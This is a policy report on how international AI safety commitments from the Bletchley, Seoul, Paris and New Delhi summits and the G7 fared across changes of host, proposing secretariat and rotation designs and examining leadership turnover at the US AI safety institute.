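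Counting documents also exaggerates how well the companies kept their word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague to check whether a company had kept them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, finds that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, and that outside checks on compliance remain limited. The companies had promised thresholds in Seoul, so a framework without clear ones does little more than meet the letter of that commitment.

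The frameworks also change after publication. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. A revision isn't a breach in itself, because the signatories agreed to keep their policies up to date (Wilhelm, 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). But somebody has to compare the versions to see whether a threshold has changed, and no summit text assigns that job to the next host.

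By the summer of 2026, the pressure on companies to maintain the safety frameworks they had first promised at a summit came from American and EU law more than from summit hosts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal compliance deadlines approached, though it judged that these still had "weak teeth". The EU's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

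### Two promises by governments

The ministers' promise on thresholds had the same deadline as the companies' promise but fared much worse. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* had presented it as a first step towards global standards. Yet neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a proposal or even the word "threshold". The promises probably fared differently because of how they assigned responsibility. Each of twenty named companies had promised its own document, so METR could list those that had not published one. The ministers had jointly planned to "collaborate" on proposals, so no particular ministry was at fault when none appeared.

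The network of institutes had its own staff and did better. According to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, it formed in autumn 2024, when the United States announced it with members including Australia, France and the EU. The Paris signatories did not mention it a few months later. The New Delhi declaration refers to an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", but this is a different body, meant to pool research capacity. Meanwhile, Kraus reports that several safety institutes kept testing models together and that Canada's signed a memorandum with Britain's.

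The network survived with a new name and narrower aims. The British and American institutes both lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and late that year the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Measurement had always been part of its purpose, but the Seoul plan was broader and included monitoring the harm that AI systems cause. The joint tests alone might not reveal this narrowing, and a reader of the summit declarations alone would conclude that the network had disappeared.

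### More signatures and fewer promises

More governments endorsed the declaration at New Delhi in February 2026 than at earlier summits, but they agreed to less. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 88 countries and organisations behind the declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris, where the United States and Britain both declined. At least 26 of them endorsed the New Delhi text, the first since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed.

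*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) keeps almost nothing from Bletchley. The copy published online by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", or the name of any earlier summit. The signatories recognised the importance of "security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures", which may faintly reflect the Seoul commitments. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Fortune called the week thin on binding commitments, but nothing that governments signed at Bletchley or Seoul was binding either. The larger change was that governments had stopped making promises about danger.

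| Commitment | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Activity by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep meeting (Bletchley) | Renewed | Text names other meetings, not the next summit | Reworded as "continued cooperation" | Geneva in 2027, United Arab Emirates in 2028 |
| Shared scientific view of the risks (Bletchley) | Renewed | Reworded as support for a UN scientific panel | Reworded as understanding "security aspects" | New edition of the safety report in 2026 |
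| Research network, later a network of institutes (Bletchley) | Renewed and made more specific | Dropped | Dropped | Continues under a new name |
| Proposals for risk thresholds (Seoul) | Made | Dropped | Dropped | No proposal in any later summit text |
| Company safety frameworks (Seoul) | Made | Reworded as "we note" | Reworded, without naming the commitments | 12 of 20 companies in December 2025, some since revised |

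Four of the five commitments led to work that continues in some form, and in each case people other than the current host keep it going. Scientists write the report, institutes run the network, companies maintain the frameworks, and each new host has its own reasons to hold a summit. The commitment on thresholds is the one clear failure, and it needed a host or a group of ministries to call the next meeting. Five commitments are too few to prove the pattern, but the G7's record fits it.

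### The G7 from Hiroshima to Alberta

Kraus traces the G7's interest in AI back to 1982, when French president François Mitterrand mentioned it in an address. AI then almost disappeared from G7 documents until 2016. In 2018, under Canada's presidency, leaders committed to encouraging industry to address a list of issues that included "safety". In 2020, G7 countries and like-minded governments set up the Global Partnership on AI to promote responsible use of the technology. G7 leaders voiced support for it in 2021 and 2022, although AI wasn't central to either summit. The partnership is now part of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries with a permanent staff.

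Japan made AI the main achievement of its 2023 G7 presidency. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's recommendations include investing in safety research and cybersecurity, and testing models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and the ability to self-replicate. A year later the Seoul signatories promised to support putting the code into practice. In Paris the signatories acknowledged the Hiroshima process in a list of existing initiatives, but the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention it.

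| G7 host | AI in the G7's texts | The Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2023 | Opportunities and risks, with a code that concentrates on risks | G7 adopts it |
| Italy, 2024 | Opportunities and risks together | OECD tries out a system for reporting on it |
| Canada, 2025 | Almost entirely benefits | OECD opens reporting and publishes the first reports |

Under Italy's G7 presidency, ministers adopted an action plan for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" at work, which repeatedly mentioned risks. Even a G7 paper on AI in tourism had several pages on potential harms. Under Canada's presidency, the leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity does not contain the word "safety". Kraus reads its main concerns as the strain on power grids and the exclusion of people from the technology's benefits. It does not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological attacks.

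By then the G7 had passed follow-up on the code to the OECD, which in February 2025 opened a system through which developers answer standard questions about how they apply it. About twenty organisations filed reports in the first round that spring, a few weeks before the Canadian summit. Reporting is voluntary and the companies write their own answers, so it is a weak form of monitoring. But it went ahead in the same year that the leaders stopped discussing most of the risks it covers.

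Kraus wrote in August 2025, before France took over the presidency for 2026. Someone auditing the French year would check whether the leaders' text names the code, whether it asks companies to report again, and whether ministers restored mention of any of the risks that disappeared under Canada. Whether the text includes the word "safety" would matter least, because a G7 text can easily mention safety without assigning anyone a task.

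### What the hosts chose and what the United States changed

Kraus blames the retreat from AI risk on several forces and puts the change of American administration first. The Biden administration had led much of the earlier cooperation. Ben Buchanan, then White House AI adviser, said the Hiroshima code was "built heavily upon" promises companies had made to the administration. The Trump administration thinks regulation will hold back American companies and distrusts foreign rules, especially the EU's. Some Republicans also suspect that "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing social policy. The Hiroshima code does touch on misinformation, diversity and climate change, and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas".

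Kraus also cites competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI makes money. These forces matter most for France, whose change of course began long before Donald Trump's election in November 2024. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that compliance costs under the Act "could kill Mistral".

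Judging by these dates, the Paris agenda was largely France's own choice. Velasco described its five workstreams before the summit: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance. Safety was one part of the trust workstream. Trump had been back in office for three weeks when the summit opened, which was enough time to influence the final wording but not the plan. Vice President JD Vance complained at the summit of "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States refused to sign the final text, so if France weakened it to please Washington, that did not secure a US signature.

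Canada had far less freedom. A summit host can publish a declaration without the United States, as France did, but a G7 statement without it would no longer be a statement of the G7. The comparison with Italy also supports Kraus. Risks stayed on the agenda when the chair passed from Japan to Italy while Joe Biden was president, but largely disappeared when it passed to Canada after Trump returned. Kraus adds that foreign leaders trying to calm their relations with Washington may hesitate to raise policies it dislikes. Canada had particular reason to hesitate, since Trump was imposing tariffs and talking of annexing it.

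Even so, American pressure doesn't obviously explain the whole omission. Trump was also president in 2018, when Canada chaired the G7 and the leaders' text included "safety". The comparison is imperfect, because by 2025 the word had become more partisan and the industry far more valuable. But the 2025 White House plan itself addressed some AI risks, so Washington might have accepted a sentence on biological threats. The absence of one suggests that Canada either didn't try very hard or had its own reasons to talk about growth.

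New Delhi is the hardest case to explain. Its seven themes, among them access to AI resources, skills and economic growth, look like the host's own, but they also continue an emphasis that was already strong in Paris, which India co-chaired, according to Business Standard. The New Delhi text omits the word "safety". India had no objection to the word a year earlier, when it signed the Paris statement, which calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain refused the Paris text but accepted the New Delhi one. The word may have been dropped to win their signatures, though a text meant for some ninety governments and organisations would tend to lose anything contentious. Only the drafts could show which sentences India removed, and at whose request.

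The summits and the G7 together had five changes of host in which both hosts issued a text. Earlier promises survived in the two that took place entirely under Biden, from Britain to South Korea and from Japan to Italy. They were weakened in the three where the new host's meeting took place under Trump. This favours Kraus's main explanation, but France would probably have given safety less priority under any American president, which would explain one of the three losses.

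A rule that kept old promises on the agenda would have forced France to discuss the thresholds in Paris, because the obstacle there was the host's own priorities. It would have helped much less in Alberta, where one government could block the text. Sending the work to the OECD before the politics changed, as the G7 did, was better protection in that case.

### The choice in Geneva

Switzerland will face both problems in June 2027. The gaps between summits have been growing. Seoul came just over six months after Bletchley, Paris almost nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi, so a promise left out at Geneva will go longer without another chance to be included than one left out in 2024.

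The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its two priorities as using AI for prosperity and progress and fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" was missing in New Delhi, although safe use is narrower than the safety of the models themselves. The description counts Geneva as the fifth summit in the series but mentions none of the earlier commitments. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, La Télé reported. None of these was the subject of the Seoul thresholds.

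Switzerland, the 2027 host, has more contact, or at least more public contact, with the hosts before and after it than Korea had with France about France's plans. Switzerland prepared its bid in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and Swissinfo (2026) reported that the Swiss president has promised to work with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. This contact helps with venues, invitations and perhaps themes. It does less to preserve the Bletchley and Seoul promises, because Switzerland would inherit its agenda from India, which had already left them out.

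The Swiss plan a series of preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, where governments, companies and researchers can propose topics. Someone could present the list of twenty companies there, showing which have published a framework and what has changed in it since, and ask the ministers who promised thresholds in 2024 what became of them. This needs no new agreement, and Washington could not veto it by refusing to sign the final declaration. The sponsors can't block it either, if the government keeps its word, reported by ICTjournal, that they will have no influence on the official agenda. The Swiss would lose some goodwill among the 27 countries that promised thresholds, and Switzerland is itself one of them.

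## Choosing how to rotate the chair

A forum with a permanent chair would have no handovers, so governments that want their promises to last need a good reason to rotate the chair. They have several, and the harm from rotation depends on how they arrange it.

### Whether to rotate at all

China and the United States have each set up an AI body that they run themselves. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. A country that runs such a body can give it a permanent office and a budget,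 and in July the department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. But Washington and Beijing don't negotiate with each other in either body.

A rotating chair lets rivals join the same forum, because neither has to accept the other's capital as its permanent seat. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues point out in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the summit series is the only AI forum outside the UN where China considers itself a founding member. China does not see the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to set global rules. The United States has similar doubts about the UN. When the General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported that Lovelace, speaking for the United States, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes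 might influence. Almost any permanent home would put off either China or the United States, the two countries that matter most.

Rotation also gives each country a reason to work hard while it holds the chair. According to Vaznonytė, EU governments often treat the presidency as a once-in-a-decade opportunity. Research by Cross and Vaznonytė found that laws pass faster when the presiding country cares about the subject and runs its own government well. Small countries gain most, since the chair lets them take initiatives they otherwise couldn't.

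This benefit may be smaller for AI. Vaznonytė finds that presidencies can lead effectively in a crisis that affects member states in similar ways, but that a shock that hits them unevenly increases disagreement. Computing power for AI is very unevenly distributed. Tanner and colleagues cite UN panel figures showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A small country in the chair can bring governments together, but it has little to offer or withhold when the United States and China disagree.

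Britain spent money and prestige on founding the AI summits because it was the host. It called the Bletchley summit, commissioned a scientific report, supplied the report's staff and lined up the next two hosts. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit much of the early success to letting each host shape its own event. A prime minister who wants the summit to succeed lends it prestige, which negotiators can use to get promises from other governments and companies.

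However, this evidence supports choosing eager hosts more than rotation. The summits had no rotation in 2023, and Britain hosted because it wanted to. The company commitments came from Seoul, which Britain and South Korea organised together. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, led British preparations for Bletchley and was a lead British negotiator for Seoul. During their most productive months, the summits therefore had a new host but kept some of the same people, and either could explain the results. Velasco and colleagues also warn that later hosts may know less about advanced AI than the first ones did.

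The series already has hosts up to 2028, and Swiss officials said in May 2026 that Japan had expressed interest too, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). With willing hosts available, a fixed order has little advantage, and it makes everyone wait for a turn. Velasco and colleagues list sixteen possible members of a core group of leading AI powers. If the chair rotated yearly among them, each would have a turn every sixteen years, compared with every 13.5 years in the EU.

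They propose moving the summit between regions, with core members in the region bidding to host it two years ahead. Bids would show which countries have the money and interest. But Switzerland, the 2027 host, is not among their sixteen core members, so the rule would have excluded it, even though it is neutral and offered to host almost exactly two years ahead. To get round this, Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading AI state and another country host together. This would keep expertise involved and spread ownership, but the two hosts could deadlock if they disagreed.

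### How to link one chair to the next

The EU and the G20, a group of large economies whose presidency changes every year, both link successive chairs in groups of three. EU presidencies form fixed *trios*, each with a common 18-month programme. In the G20's *troika*, the previous, current and next chairs work together, so one country leaves and another joins each year.

Under the trio, two of every three handovers are between countries that planned together, and the third brings in an entirely new group. Under the troika, two of the three countries stay at every handover. Each country takes part for three years, so at least one government that was in the group when a promise was made will still be there two years later. By the following year, none of the original group will be left.

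Velasco and colleagues draw on both models without quite choosing between them. They define a troika as the previous, current and next hosts, but they also want three successive hosts to agree on a shared programme, as EU presidencies do. The difference matters because a fixed group of three yearly hosts would be replaced all at once every three years.

Researchers disagree about whether presidency trios have produced continuity in the EU. Vaznonytė draws on earlier studies to give several reasons for doubt. The EU groups countries into trios for geographical diversity, as Batory and Puetter (2013) describe. All three governments write the programme, which often makes it broad enough to include everyone's priorities. Jensen and Nedergaard (2014) found that the ministries coordinating a presidency took more interest in the trio than the specialist ministries that handle the files. Grumbinaitė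 (2018) found that programmes tend to be out of date by the end of the 18 months.

The largest swings in the weight that presidencies give to topics have shrunk, but presidencies since the Lisbon Treaty have still differed by about 30%, much the same as over the whole period from 1997 to 2017. The trio's own effect is also hard to isolate, because the treaty changed the presidency's powers soon after trios began. Vaznonytė credits the common programme with helping to stop chairs from launching new issues, but it doesn't stop them from neglecting old ones.

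The AI summits have already tried some overlap between hosts. Britain, the previous host, helped run the Seoul summit, where every Bletchley promise survived. India, the next host, co-chaired the Paris summit, where the ministers' promise on risk thresholds disappeared. The American election makes this comparison weak evidence, but the contrast fits the idea that an outgoing host defends its own promises while an incoming host has none to defend. A full troika in Paris would have been South Korea, France and India. Only South Korea had hosted the summit that produced the thresholds promise, and under the 2025 proposal France would have kept the final word on its summit's results.

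A troika would therefore work better if the outgoing host had a specific job, such as reporting to the next summit on the promises made at its own. A government that spent money and prestige on a declaration has the most to lose if everyone ignores it. The officials who meet between summits should come from the ministries and institutes that do the work, because the EU's coordinating ministries stayed in contact but had little effect on the policy files. Since 18 months is already too long for an EU programme, a plan for advanced AI needs revising at least once a year.

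Switzerland's contacts with the hosts before and after it are looser than a troika. In October 2026 the Swiss president still called India a key partner, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026), but the relationship depends on goodwill, so either government could let it lapse.

### What permanent staff should do

A *standing secretariat* is a permanent staff that serves a body regardless of who chairs it. Velasco and colleagues set out three options for the AI summits. Under light coordination, as in the G7, the host does nearly everything with a small team. This is cheap and flexible but leaves incomplete records. A hybrid keeps a small core team from one summit to the next and lets the host add its own people. A formal secretariat is independent of the host and often belongs to an international organisation. The UN's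 climate secretariat, for example, organises the yearly climate conferences.

A treaty usually creates an international secretariat, and the summits follow. The AI series would instead have to add a secretariat to meetings that already exist. Velasco and colleagues think this keeps early costs low but could make later negotiations harder. They recommend the hybrid, which could grow as needed.

Eighteen months later, an update of the memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), found that little of this had happened.

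| Design choice | Recommendation in January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of host | Next three hosts named within six months, later ones two years ahead | Hosts announced up to 2028 |
| Staff | A small core team kept from summit to summit | Ad hoc secretariat |
| Agenda | Three successive hosts follow a shared programme | Each host decides |
| Participants | A core group for advanced AI and a wider one for its public benefits | Recommended again |
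| Technical meetings | One between each pair of summits | Recommended again |

The summit series has carried out, several months late, the only recommendation that rewards governments for acting, since a country that volunteers early gets to host a summit. The others ask governments to spend money or give up some control. The Swiss may do more. At a workshop in May 2026, Swiss officials said they wanted continuity in the series' work and were considering how to make it more institutional, according to the Global Network Initiative. But the arrangements announced since then are for a single event, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) keeps the preparations within the federal administration.

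Cost is not a strong objection to a small secretariat, though it is a common one. If six people cost 200,000 Swiss francs each per year, including offices and travel, the total would be 1.2 million francs, a fifth of the expected cost of the main event in Geneva. It is harder to get governments to agree on who pays, and to keep paying in years when they are not hosting.

Capture is a more serious worry. A permanent office can protect a forum from its most powerful members, but it also gives influence to the country or organisation that houses it. Velasco and colleagues note that the OECD's support for the G20 has been controversial, and that China is not an OECD member. The American objections to the UN panel would probably also apply to a secretariat at the UN. Splitting the funding and staff among several governments would reduce the risk, as would giving the office very little to decide.

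The objection that hosts would care less is the hardest to judge. Velasco and colleagues worry that too many fixed rules would keep a host from fitting the summit to its own interests, which is why leaders take part. They consider sustained political will more important than any particular design. The EU offers some reassurance. Vaznonytė finds that governments there still regard the presidency as a rare opportunity, even though it no longer chairs the leaders' summits, its most glamorous work. But EU countries take the chair because it is their turn, whereas AI summit hosts volunteer and could stop.

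The risk is smaller if the staff take over only the jobs that bring a host no public credit. At the May 2026 workshop, participants from five regions asked for reviews between summits, some independent monitoring, and a public register that gives each commitment a named owner and a deadline. Six people could run the register and the expert meetings while the host kept control of the theme, guest list and new initiatives. A host would have little reason to object to the register, because it would list what governments had already promised in public.

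### Which work to take away from the host

Some work should not depend on a host at all. The G7 passed reporting on the Hiroshima code to the OECD, and the arrangement has now outlasted another change of chair. Tanner and colleagues report that the reporting framework was updated in May 2026, around a meeting of the G7's digital ministers in France. The leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process.

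The AI summits did something similar with the International AI Safety Report. Britain, as host at Bletchley, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to write a shared account of the science, with a secretariat in its AI safety institute. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they choose a long-term international home. The UK AI Security Institute says it did so for the interim edition of May 2024, and it was still doing so for the second full edition in February 2026, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026). Bengio has chaired every edition, while the summits moved from South Korea to France and then to India and the agenda changed each time.

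The report's rules also let governments object to findings but not remove them. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, while more than 100 experts had full discretion over the content. The panel gives only technical feedback, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). The update came out in November 2025, between two summits, so work on the report does not have to wait for a summit host.

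The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out a different arrangement for the UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and elect their own chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly's terms also cover the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days.

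| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bengio for every edition so far | Bengio and Maria Ressa, elected by the members | Two diplomats, new for each meeting |
| Members' term | None fixed for the writers | Three years | None |
| Staff | British AI institute | UN staff, within existing resources | UN staff, within existing resources |
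| Money | Britain commissions it | Existing budgets and voluntary gifts | Existing budgets and voluntary gifts |
| Next point of danger | Whenever Britain stops, if no other home exists | Review in the Assembly's 82nd session, end of all terms in February 2029 | The same review |

The International AI Safety Report has dependable staff but a weak mandate. No treaty obliges Britain to continue it, and more than two years after the Bletchley summit Britain had not found an international body to host the report. The UN panel has a stronger mandate but less dependable staff. A majority in the General Assembly can keep the panel going over any one government's objections, and the Assembly appointed its members despite American criticism. But the Assembly gave it no new budget, so the panel competes with other UN work for the same staff.

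The UN panel's terms are also badly timed. All 40 run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, and the founding resolution does not specify whether members can serve again. The whole panel could therefore leave three weeks after a new American president takes office. Before that, in the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue. Bengio chairs one scientific body and co-chairs the other, which helps keep their findings consistent, but both would lose a leader at once if Bengio stepped down.

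The Dialogue's chairs change every year, but the Assembly limited what a new pair can do. It listed the subjects in advance, including "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and required a presentation of the panel's report at every meeting. The co-chairs identify the main topics and write the summary, but they can't drop the presentation, much as an EU presidency has little control over a working party that meets every week.

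That protection was useful at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026 with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. Tanner and colleagues report that, of the groups consulted beforehand, only governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most others ranked safety first. Chairs who took their agenda from governments alone might have given safety less time. The Dialogue's future is uncertain, however. The Assembly decided that it should meet every year but arranged locations only for 2026 and 2027, and participants in a July discussion described its mandate as covering only one more meeting.

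None of these bodies checks whether governments have done what they promised. Both scientific groups avoid policy recommendations, and the UN panel's co-chairs said that making them would politicise its evidence. Avoiding them helps the scientific work continue when the host changes, but it also means that neither group will ask ministers what has become of their risk thresholds. The yearly technical meeting that Velasco and colleagues propose could ask, because they want it to track progress on earlier commitments. The meeting's date, its chair and that agenda item would have to be outside the next host's control.

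### A checklist for a new forum

A designer can check a draft set of rules against the following points before governments sign it.

1. Name the members who would leave if one country held the chair permanently. If there are none, don't rotate.
2. Choose each host two years ahead, and ask for a budget and a named lead official as part of the offer.
3. Make sure that at least two of the three linked chairs stay on at every handover, and that specialists attend their meetings.
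4. Require each outgoing host to report to the next summit on the promises made at its own.
5. Pay for a few permanent staff from several governments' contributions, committed for longer than one host's turn.
6. Let those staff publish the register of promises without the host's approval, with an owner and a date for every entry.
7. Give yearly scientific reports and technical reviews their own chair and dates, and decide in advance who takes over if the main funder withdraws.
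8. Leave the host the theme, the guest list and at least one new initiative to announce.
9. Put the end of every chair's turn, member's term, grant and mandate on one calendar. Move any that fall together, especially around January 2029.

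## Keeping knowledge when leaders and staff leave

Permanent staff can protect a promise only if they know what it meant and why their predecessors made it. *Institutional memory* is what an organisation knows about its own past decisions and their reasons, held in people, records and routines. Outsiders, such as the companies and foreign agencies it works with, also hold some of it. The US AI safety institute has lost three directors since February 2024, one after four days, which has put its institutional memory under unusual strain.

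### How organisations forget

Staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as which company's lawyers objected to a clause or why a test that looks redundant is needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* puts the combined service of everyone who has left the US Energy Department under the second Trump administration at 29,792 years. Nearly 90% of those who left were career employees, while over a third of the people hired in the same period were political staff, who serve limited terms. The total measures lost experience but doesn't show which jobs the department now does worse.

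A departure matters less when more colleagues know the same things. Suppose each member of staff has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. If only one person knows why the institute set a risk threshold at a certain level, the chance that this person is still there after three years is 0.8³, or about 51%. If three people know, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (1 − 0.51)³, or about 88%. This assumes that they leave independently, but a reorganisation can remove all three at once.

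Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public administration, argued in *Institutional Amnesia* (2000) that governments were getting worse at remembering even as they became able to store far more information. He blamed repeated restructuring, faster movement of staff, changes of computer system and a management culture that valued novelty. He supported this hypothesis with examples, not measurements. For *Explaining Institutional Amnesia in Government* (2019), Alastair Stark asked officials in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom about the problem, and reorganisation and turnover featured heavily in their accounts. When a team breaks up, its files usually survive somewhere, but the people who inherit them don't know what to look for.

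Routines are more robust because a newcomer can follow one without knowing where it came from. The weekly meeting of the EU's environment working party continues no matter who attends. But people who follow a routine without knowing its purpose can't tell when it has stopped being useful, and can't defend it when a new director wants to cancel it.

Jack Corbett, Dennis Grube and colleagues (2018) questioned the idea of a single store of memory in *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* Using four case studies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, they describe memory as a set of competing accounts that people inside and outside government keep alive by retelling them. No one version is the organisation's own. This helps explain why a policy can outlast the department that ran it, since charities, firms and former officials still remember it. However, outside contacts remember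 selectively. If officials forget the details of an agreement to test a company's models, the company will probably remember them, but its version is likely to suit its own interests.

The formality of a system for recording lessons can also discourage people from using it. Heidi Hardt's *NATO's Lessons in Crisis* (2018) draws on 120 senior figures at the alliance. NATO has an office in Lisbon that collects lessons from its operations, but officials made little use of the formal process to report strategic errors, because admitting one could damage their reputation. They relied instead on private conversations, personal notes and crisis exercises. This worked while the people who knew about the errors were there, but it left NATO's memory of its mistakes dependent on a small number of long-serving staff. An AI evaluator who realises that last year's test missed a dangerous capability faces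 the same choice between reporting it formally and telling a colleague privately.

### What turnover costs

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimated in *Moving On* (Sasse and Norris, 2019) that staff movement cost Whitehall departments between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That is a small sum for a civil service whose pay bill runs to many billions. Sasse and Norris were more worried about harms they couldn't put a figure on, such as major projects that repeatedly changed leader and ministers who got advice from people new to the subject. They attributed much of the movement to pay, since officials got little reward for building expertise in a job and had to change posts to earn more.

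A study of Brazilian schools comes closer to measuring the damage. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) used a *regression discontinuity* design, comparing municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with those where it narrowly won. In such close elections, the two groups should differ only in the change of party, so later differences between them can reasonably be attributed to that change.

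Test scores in schools run by the municipality fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations after a change of party in the mayor's office. A fall of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to around the 47th or 48th percentile. New mayors had also replaced many more head teachers. Scores did not fall in local schools outside the municipality's control, so a change in the local economy or in parents' attitudes is unlikely to have been the cause.

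The effect on each pupil is small, but it applies to every pupil in the affected schools. The study also can't fully separate the effect of lost knowledge from that of changed priorities, because a new party brings both. A school has a curriculum, a timetable and textbooks that help it keep running when its head changes. An AI testing team has few people and few established practices, so it might lose more with each departure, but nobody has measured this.

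David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared the grades that the George W. Bush administration gave to US federal programmes run by political appointees and by career officials. The appointees' programmes scored lower on average. Appointees tended to have more formal education and more experience of private management, but career managers had spent longer in their posts and knew the bureau better, and both of these were associated with higher grades. Presidents may put appointees in charge of programmes that are already in trouble, which would exaggerate the difference.

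Anne Joseph O'Connell's *Vacant Offices* (2009) found that the top jobs needing Senate approval were empty or filled by acting officials between 15% and 25% of the time from 1977 to 2005. An acting head can keep an agency running but has less authority to start anything new, and staff have reason to put off hard questions until a permanent head arrives.

### Three directors and an acting one

The US AI Safety Institute, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began with Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (Commerce Department, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Five more people later joined the leadership team, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

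Kelly served for a year, during which the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). Kelly left about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Its parent agency, NIST, had no settled leadership either. Axios (2025) reported in February that NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, could serve only until about August and that no successor had been nominated. A NIST (2025) slide announcing leadership changes that June names seven people, six of them in acting posts.

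In April 2026, fourteen months after Kelly left, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Burns was out within days, and accounts of why differ. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, relayed a Washington Post report that the administration asked Burns to resign once the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal battle with the government over military uses of its models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes the departure to the Anthropic connection and gives the tenure as four days. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still being hired when the department picked someone else. On either account, Burns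 had no time to learn anything a successor would need.

That successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes an unnamed Commerce official as saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although in April the department had called Fall simply "the next Director". The department expected to announce a replacement within weeks.

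On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute still had no permanent leader. Its acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs NIST. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), and was sworn in as NIST director on 30 June, only weeks before he became the institute's acting director.

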